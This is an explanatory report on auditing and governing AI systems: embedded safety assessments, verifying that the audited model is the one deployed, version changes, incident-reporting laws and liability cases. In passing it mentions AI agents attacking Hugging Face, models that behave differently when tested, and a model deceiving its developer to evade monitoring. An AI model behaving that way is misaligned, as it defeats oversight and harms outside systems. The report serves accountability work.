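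OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before talking in depth with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

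The companies keep different limits on publication:

| Assessor | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | In the research assessment, any non-public information; under the terms announced in October, only the set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; also anything learned from talking to employees that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
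| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and every result about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three assessors can tell the public if these limits affected their conclusions, and Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most damaging limit, because customers and outside researchers cannot test those models themselves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay with a fixed end is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit.

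These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can narrow them or let them lapse. But in July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of this kind. New York's experience suggests that Illinois will also need people who read the audits and can recognise a bad one.

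Auditors may also have little to check. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could verify or refute (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The screener's auditor at least has a ratio and a threshold, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Certifying that a frontier developer follows its own safety policy may not show that its model is safe.

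### Showing the auditor a different model

A vendor can pass a sound audit by showing the auditor a different model from the one used on applicants. It could give the auditor a carefully balanced model and the employer a cheaper one. It could also swap models the week after the audit, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone, because an engineer found a faster version.

The auditor can hash the weights file that the vendor gives her, but she can't see which file the vendor's server loads for real applicants, so the hash doesn't show that the audited model is the one in use. Submitting CVs through the employer's ordinary careers page and comparing their scores with the audited copy's may reveal a switch, but matching scores are evidence only about those CVs.

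A zero-knowledge proof gives a stronger guarantee. It lets the vendor prove a statement about its model without revealing the weights. Here the statement has the form

C(x, w) = y

where x is the text of a CV, w is the secret weights, y is the score and C is the model's calculation written out as additions and multiplications. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights but doesn't reveal them.
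2. During the audit, each score comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. During real use, the vendor supplies the same kind of proof for each applicant's score, or for any that the auditor selects.
4. The auditor's computer checks the proofs against the commitment. A vendor that used other weights has practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

The auditor can check the calculation without repeating all of it. Many of these systems encode its steps as a polynomial, such as 3x² + 2x + 1 but far longer, which the auditor checks at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the auditor picks a point at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a one in a trillion chance of matching the true one.

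### What the proofs cost now

As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than simply running the model, citing work from 2024. In November, Anthropic and several universities released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes. The team tested it on a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures:

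| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one high-end processor |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Processor time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

A company that answers millions of questions an hour couldn't afford to do this for every answer, but the screener's vendor could. If each application takes 1,024 tokens, proving all 100,000 would keep one such processor busy for about 11 days a year, which would cost less than $800 at a rent of $3 an hour. The proofs would fill almost 2 terabytes, but the vendor doesn't have to make them all. After the vendor has recorded its scores, the auditor could pick 300 decisions at random and demand proofs for those. If the vendor had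 used scores from another model in 1% of cases, she would have a 95% chance of catching it. Checking the 300 proofs would take her computer under an hour and a half.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) also finds that full proofs are best suited to on-demand audits. For busy systems, it describes methods that need less computation, including one that proves a random sample of answers and protects the record of the rest with a hash chain.

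The paper uses the Volkswagen scandal of 2015 to illustrate why such proofs are needed. The company's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. But the same software ran in the test and on the road, so a proof that it hadn't changed would not have exposed the fraud. Nor would the proofs expose a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them. They also don't cover the converter that prepares the CV or the employee who sets the cutoff, and they don't show that a score is fair. The guarantee also requires some trust, because Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's published paper, formally verified protocol and running code all match.

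### When software is easier to audit than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can rerun an algorithm on the same CV with a different name but can't do this with a recruiter, so researchers testing human decisions have to approach many employers. In a well-known experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that those with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. This was good evidence about employers in general, but it couldn't show whether any particular employer discriminated.

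An auditor can send the screener 4,000 CVs in an afternoon, then send them again with only the names changed. Because each CV is compared with itself, she can detect much smaller effects than she could by comparing separate groups of applicants. Suppose changing the names alters 120 decisions, 90 in favour of white-sounding names and 30 against, a net effect of only 1.5 percentage points. If names didn't matter, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million audits. With two separate groups of 4,000 applicants and a selection rate of about 20%, a gap of 1.5 points or more would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

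The argument depends on data and access that a vendor can easily withhold. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep an algorithm's training data and other components and make them available for examination. The auditor also needs permission to send as many queries as she wants to the version that applicants face, using CVs that don't look like a test. If any of these is missing, the screener may be harder to audit than a recruiter, whom a court can at least question under oath. Software also makes only part of the hiring decision. Recruiters still choose among the 20,000 or so applicants the screener passes to them each year, and to audit that stage, the auditor must again compare groups of real people.

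## Keeping the evidence valid when the system changes

Suppose the auditor tested version 4.2 of the screener on applications for warehouse and crane jobs in Ireland. Her report is evidence about that version in that setting. If the vendor releases version 4.3 a month later, or the employer starts using 4.2 for office jobs, nobody knows whether her findings still hold until someone checks.

Changes to conventional software can also invalidate earlier evidence about it, but the problem is worse for a learned system when retraining may have changed every weight. Evidence about a learned system can also go out of date when the system stays the same but the people it is used to assess change.

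| Change | What may no longer hold | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer applications | Every result measured on the old weights | Accuracy and impact ratios, on fresh applications |
| A new version of the underlying model | The same, plus any prompt or cutoff tuned to the old model | The same, and a comparison of old and new scores |
| A new prompt or tool | Results for any decision that uses it | Name-swap tests, and CVs with instructions hidden in them |
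| A new processor or number format | Decisions close to the cutoff | Stored applications, on both machines |
| Different applicants or jobs | The accuracy figure, even though the model is the same | A random sample of recent applications |

The vendor should therefore store a list of what each approval covered: the hash of the weights, the prompt, the converter's version, the cutoff, the hardware, and the jobs and applicants the tests represented. It can then compare this list with the version fields in the log to find any decision that came from a combination nobody approved.

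### A more accurate version that rejects more good candidates

Suppose version 4.2 of the screener agrees with a panel of recruiters on 90% of applications and version 4.3 agrees on 92%. The new version corrects 7% of cases and breaks 5%. Because the screener answers only yes or no, each of these cases is a changed decision. So 12,000 of 100,000 applicants would get a different answer, which can't be worked out from the 2-point gain alone.

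Much depends on which decisions change. This is one possibility:

| | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates passed | 10,800 | 9,800 |
| Good candidates rejected | 800 | 1,800 |
| Unsuitable candidates passed | 9,200 | 6,200 |
| Unsuitable candidates rejected | 79,200 | 82,200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |

Version 4.3 is more accurate because it passes 3,000 fewer unsuitable candidates, which saves the recruiters time. But it rejects 16% of the suitable candidates instead of 7%.

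The vendor can discover this before release with modest effort. It can run both versions on 2,500 stored applications and ask recruiters to read only the 300 or so on which the versions disagree, without telling them which version gave which answer. With the figures above, the recruiters would find about 28 good candidates whom only the new version rejects, and two or three whom only the old one rejects. The vendor also has to recalculate the impact ratios, repeat the name-swap test and remeasure how much scores vary between reruns. It can skip the tests of the file converter if the converter hasn't changed.

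The vendor should tell the employer before the switch, because the accuracy figure in the instructions for use will be out of date and the old cutoff will pass 16,000 people instead of 20,000. The recruiters need to know which kinds of mistake the new version makes more often, and the auditor needs to know that her report describes a version no longer in use. If the change is a substantial modification under the AI Act, the vendor must also assess the system again and update its declaration.

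Applicants don't usually need to hear about a new version. But if the update fixes a known fault, such as the converter dropping jobs from two-column CVs, the employer has learned that some past rejections were wrong. It should rerun those applications and contact the people affected, because otherwise the fix won't help our applicant.

### Freezing the model

The simplest way to keep evidence valid is to leave the system unchanged. EASA takes this approach to learning during flight, and many medical device makers choose it for commercial reasons. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that an update in Europe may require a new conformity assessment, so manufacturers often sell a static model to avoid the paperwork and cost. But a static model keeps its faults and gradually loses accuracy as patients, medical practice and measuring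 equipment change.

The AI Act exempts designs already on the market, but a vendor could lose that exemption by making a large improvement. This gives vendors another reason to freeze their designs.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA (2025) reissued the following August, describes three parts:

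1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The plan can cover models that update themselves automatically. If a new version misses its targets, or the manufacturer departs from the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need to make a new submission before releasing that version. Selling the changed device without one would generally be illegal. The label must remain understandable to users as the device changes, so the FDA recommends that it mention the plan and describe the changes made so far.

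Another rule guards against gradual change. Most devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, competitors must compare their devices with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients. This check would catch an update that improved results for one group but worsened them for another, though individual patients could still get a different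 result from the new version.

Few manufacturers had used these plans by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 devices (17%) authorised that year. The European Commission has proposed similar plans for its medical device rules. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the manufacturer Philips, object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can predict. It therefore doesn't suit a system meant to keep learning in ways nobody has specified. This is a real limit, but a regulator could reasonably reply that nobody can test an unspecified change in advance.

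### The AI Act's "substantial modification" test

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes that the provider planned and documented during its first assessment, which resembles the FDA's approach. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, tests the rule on a retailer's applicant screener. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

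- The retailer uses the screener for all its jobs instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model every year on the same kind of data, and performance shifts slightly between groups.
- It lowers the cutoff using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on these questions. The answers depend heavily on which changes the vendor foresaw in the first assessment. CERRE notes that vendors therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define those changes. The FDA reviews that choice for medical devices, but a hiring vendor assesses its own system, so it could write "periodic model upgrades" in its file and treat almost any change as planned. A better plan would be: "Each January, retrain on the past year's applications for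 the same jobs. Release only if the new version rejects no larger a share of good candidates and changes no more than 5% of decisions." Version 4.3 would meet neither condition for release.

Harm can also come from a change that is not substantial by itself. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate but also changes which patients count as high-risk. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has modified the second system. The hospital needs to test the two systems together, and each vendor needs to warn the hospital about updates.

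### What happened to medical devices after clearance

Medical devices provide the best public record of what happens to learned systems after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of those events.

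Of the 182 events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The study's survival figures imply that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two, and under 1% a year in the two after that. Some problems evidently went undetected during approval and appeared in early use.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern but left the cause less certain. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed, after a median of 458 days.

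| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The last two rows suggest that many recalls may have concerned the equipment rather than the learned component. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a clinical study and 3.7% for one with a study, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

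Recall rates also don't show that AI devices are worse than others. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. But low rates may partly reflect how little anyone measures patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that only three of the cleared devices had been tested on them.

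The reports of harm are even harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse-event reports linked to 823 devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the events. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

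These studies provide little evidence about updates. In Lee and colleagues' data, four main causes account for 180 of the 182 recalls, so changes made after clearance caused at most two. That may be because updates are safe or because manufacturers rarely make them. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so it would have missed faults fixed without a recall.

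### When the right answer arrives late or never

A model drifts when its performance changes because the world has changed. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the mix of people changes, for example when more crane operators with foreign licences apply. In concept drift, the meaning of the same facts changes, for example when an employer buys automated cranes and an old licence no longer shows that someone can operate them.

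Drift can make a model less accurate while the computers running it appear to be working normally, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing such systems and found that few had tested their tools in realistic use.

The employer can monitor applications without knowing who deserved an interview. Banks often use the population stability index for this:

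PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Here q is a category's share of the applications when the vendor tested the model, and p is its share now. If foreign licences rise from 2% to 10% of applications, the index is 0.08 × ln 5 + (−0.08) × ln(0.90/0.98) = 0.14. A common rule of thumb is to investigate a value above 0.1 and treat one above 0.25 as a major shift. But the employer can't tell from the index whether the screener handles the newcomers badly, and the index wouldn't change at all in the case of the automated cranes.

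Random rechecks of rejections can detect a rise in errors if they are frequent and large enough. Suppose recruiters recheck 300 rejections every quarter and raise an alarm if at least seven were wrong. At the usual 1% error rate, they would raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If version 4.3 had gone live, 2.1% of rejections would be wrong, and they would notice in slightly less than half of quarters. Reading the 300 disagreements before release takes the same effort and makes the problem obvious. When drift causes the rise, there is no new version to compare, so the employer needs a larger sample. Rechecking 1,000 rejections a quarter would detect the same rise about 85% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms.

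Retraining can make missing outcomes a bigger problem. Recruiters never judged most of the applications that the screener rejected. If the vendor labels them all as failures, the new version learns to repeat the old one's mistakes, and a test with the same labels will count those mistakes as correct. The vendor should therefore split the randomly rechecked rejections between the training and test data.

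### Which errors someone must report

The people who discover a fault may have to tell a regulator. The deadlines are short, but the definitions of what must be reported exclude most of the errors described in this report.

| Rule | What makes an error reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting, for manufacturers | A death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 if urgent action is necessary |
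| EU AI Act, for providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier developers | The same | 72 hours after establishing it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |

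A single mistaken rejection would not meet any of these definitions. A screener that marked women down for their sex would probably breach European equality law, which would make the problem reportable under the AI Act, but somebody would first have to notice the pattern. Babic and colleagues similarly complain that drift and poor performance in a new population don't fit the FDA's idea of a medical device malfunction.

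The two state laws concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, materialises and causes harm;
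- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and caused a few million dollars in damage, its developer would not have to report it under these laws unless the agent had also deceived the developer in this way. Both laws require the developer to inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

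New York's deadline is shorter, and it can start before the developer has finished investigating. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reporting duty covers every frontier developer, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

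Both states keep the reports out of public records and publish only anonymised summaries, so the screener's vendor might never learn that the model its product is built on was involved in an incident. The vendor's contract should require the model's maker to tell it about incidents and new versions. The state laws also make developers publish a report for each "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial, much as the vendor does in Europe.

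### How often to update

Frequent updates repair faults quickly. If the converter drops jobs from 2% of CVs, each month's delay in fixing it affects about 170 applicants, and waiting for a yearly release could affect 2,000. Frequent updates also close security holes that attackers would otherwise exploit before the next conformity assessment. Developers can trace a new problem to its cause more easily when they frequently release small changes than when they release fifty changes at once.

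But each new version starts with little evidence of its own. If each version needs 3,000 rechecked rejections to support its claimed error rate, weekly updates would require 156,000 rechecks a year, almost twice the number of rejections. Reusing one set of labelled applications for every version would save that work, but it would make it more likely that a version passes by chance.

How quickly the vendor should release a change depends on which part of the system it affects. The vendor can fix the converter the same day, because it is ordinary code and engineers can compare the text it produces before and after the repair. Some scores will change, but only for CVs whose text changed, and recruiters can read a sample of those. New weights can affect every applicant, so the vendor should release them rarely, after running them alongside the old ones for a few weeks without using their scores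 in decisions. It should also keep the old version ready to restore. If a fault in the weights is too harmful to leave until the next release, the vendor has reason to send the affected applications to recruiters in the meantime.

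## Establishing who is liable when harm occurs

Suppose the vendor has repaired the file converter, and the employer has written to the people it wrongly rejected. The job our applicant wanted went to someone else months ago, so she wants compensation. A claimant usually has to prove that she suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, that a product was defective or someone was at fault, and that this caused the damage. She also loses if she sues the wrong defendant or the defendant has a valid defence.

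### An injury under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It treats the software's developer as a manufacturer, who is liable for harm caused by defects even without being at fault.

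Suppose an automated warehouse crane uses a camera and a learned model to avoid people. The model fails to recognise a worker carrying a large box, and the crane breaks his arm. The directive recognises his injury and the resulting loss of wages as damage. It also covers death, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

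Under the directive, the crane is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual. If the maker designed the crane to go on learning, it is also liable for harmful behaviour that the crane develops later. However, the directive doesn't specify whether one error within a known error rate shows a defect. If the model misses one person in 100,000, the maker can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. A court might do better to ask whether an ordinary proximity sensor would have stopped the crane regardless of the model's output, since it can answer that without interpreting any weights.

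Under Article 9, once the worker has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the maker to present technical material understandably. Article 10 then helps the worker with proof:

| What the worker establishes | What the court presumes |
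|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The crane broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | A defect |
| The crane was defective, and such defects typically cause such injuries | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

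The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for learned systems. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, list machine learning as an example of technical complexity and do not require a claimant to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. They also treat a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. The worker has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a maker that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence to rebut a presumption.

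He can sue the crane's maker, the supplier of a defective vision model, or both, and either may have to pay him in full. If another company substantially modifies the crane and puts it back into service, that company counts as a manufacturer too. No contract can exclude liability to him. For injuries like his, these rules remove the barrier that Nissenbaum calls "ownership without liability".

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the cause was software under the maker's control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. That argument would be weak here, because testers could have found the problem by photographing a few people with boxes.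 Following a safety rule is a defence only if the rule itself caused the defect.

### What the rejected applicant can claim

The applicant can't realistically use the directive. Her lost job is a purely economic loss, and under the recitals neither economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, that would count as damage, but she would still have to show that the screener was unsafe. Misjudging crane operators is unlikely to count as a lack of safety.

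She has other routes, each with its own difficulty:

| Route | What she must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | The employer broke the GDPR, for example by using an inaccurate record of her career, and this harmed her | Proving what the error cost her |
| Equality law | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then disprove | A dropped job isn't discrimination unless the fault affects one group more |
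| Negligence | The vendor or employer owed her a duty of care and breached it | Courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss |

Even a good claim may cost more to bring than it would recover. Suppose the employer hires one in ten of the applicants who reach a recruiter, and the job would have earned her €8,000 more before she found another. A court that valued her lost chance would award about €800, which is less than an expert witness costs. The 800 people wrongly rejected each year would together have lost €640,000, so a group claim is much more worthwhile. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to help people prove that someone's fault had caused harm through AI, but it abandoned them in 2025.

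### The vendor as the employer's agent

The best-known group claim about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in California. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. His case relies mainly on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it.

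American discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true.

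Judge Rita Lin went further on 22 June 2026, ruling that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Workday had argued that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. If other courts agree with her, a screening vendor won't be able to redirect every complaint to the employer.

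No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's attempt in November to break up this group and prevent further group claims. Workday says no evidence shows that its AI features ever scored most of these people, and that each employer's recruiters made the decisions. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

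That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. To learn anything about discrimination, the court would need rejection rates by age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Good logs would show whether a feature scored a particular applicant, and the vendor and the employers are much more likely than the applicants to have them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

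The outcome of the Workday suit matters more now because much of the enforcement against disparate impact falls to private claimants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

### Google's AI summaries

A court in Munich had to decide whose statement it is when a model writes something false. Google's search engine suggested the word "scam" after a publisher's name, and anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI summary saying that the publisher was known for dubious practices. The summary had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Two publishing companies complained to Google and then sued.

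On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements. They reworded and organised the material, included advice such as not to pay unjustified demands, and contained connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithm. The court was not persuaded by the argument that readers could check the links, because a self-contained answer gives them little reason to.

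The court issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages, and this kind of order doesn't require fault, so the ruling is better authority for stopping a false output than for compensating someone harmed by it. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

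Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim over AI summaries that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that these summaries largely repeated the search results, with a link for every statement. The two courts applied different areas of law, but both considered whether users would see the text as Google's own statement or as a presentation of what others had said.

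### Sharing fault between a driver and a manufacturer

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

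Tesla blamed McGee alone because his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, which is a failure to enforce an operational design domain. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that their lawyer also called the name "Autopilot" misleading.

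In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. A driver's obvious carelessness therefore doesn't necessarily excuse the manufacturer, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the carelessness.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. The Associated Press reported that Tesla had repeatedly denied having this evidence until the plaintiffs' expert recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Ordinary claimants usually can't afford such an expert, which is a good argument for rules like Article 9.

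The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, three states' attorneys general asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or else limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a business coalition's objection that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August.

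### When courts presume that the computer is right

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran the branches soon noticed shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office held them responsible, and many made up the shortfalls with savings or money borrowed from relatives. Helpline staff told some of them that nobody else had this problem. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office had brought about 700 of these cases as a private prosecutor.

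Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical for complex systems and thought most computer errors were easy to spot. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

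A subpostmaster could in theory produce such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for more Horizon data and argued that she couldn't have a fair trial without it, but the case went ahead. Weeks before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a bug that could corrupt branch accounts, and nobody told the defence. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money, but they convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the case would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

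Lee Castleton fared no better in civil court. He disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

In 2019 the High Court ruled on a case brought jointly by 555 claimants. It found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

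Even very reliable software can produce poor evidence of a crime. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, and software errors cause a serious false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another 14, half of all serious shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

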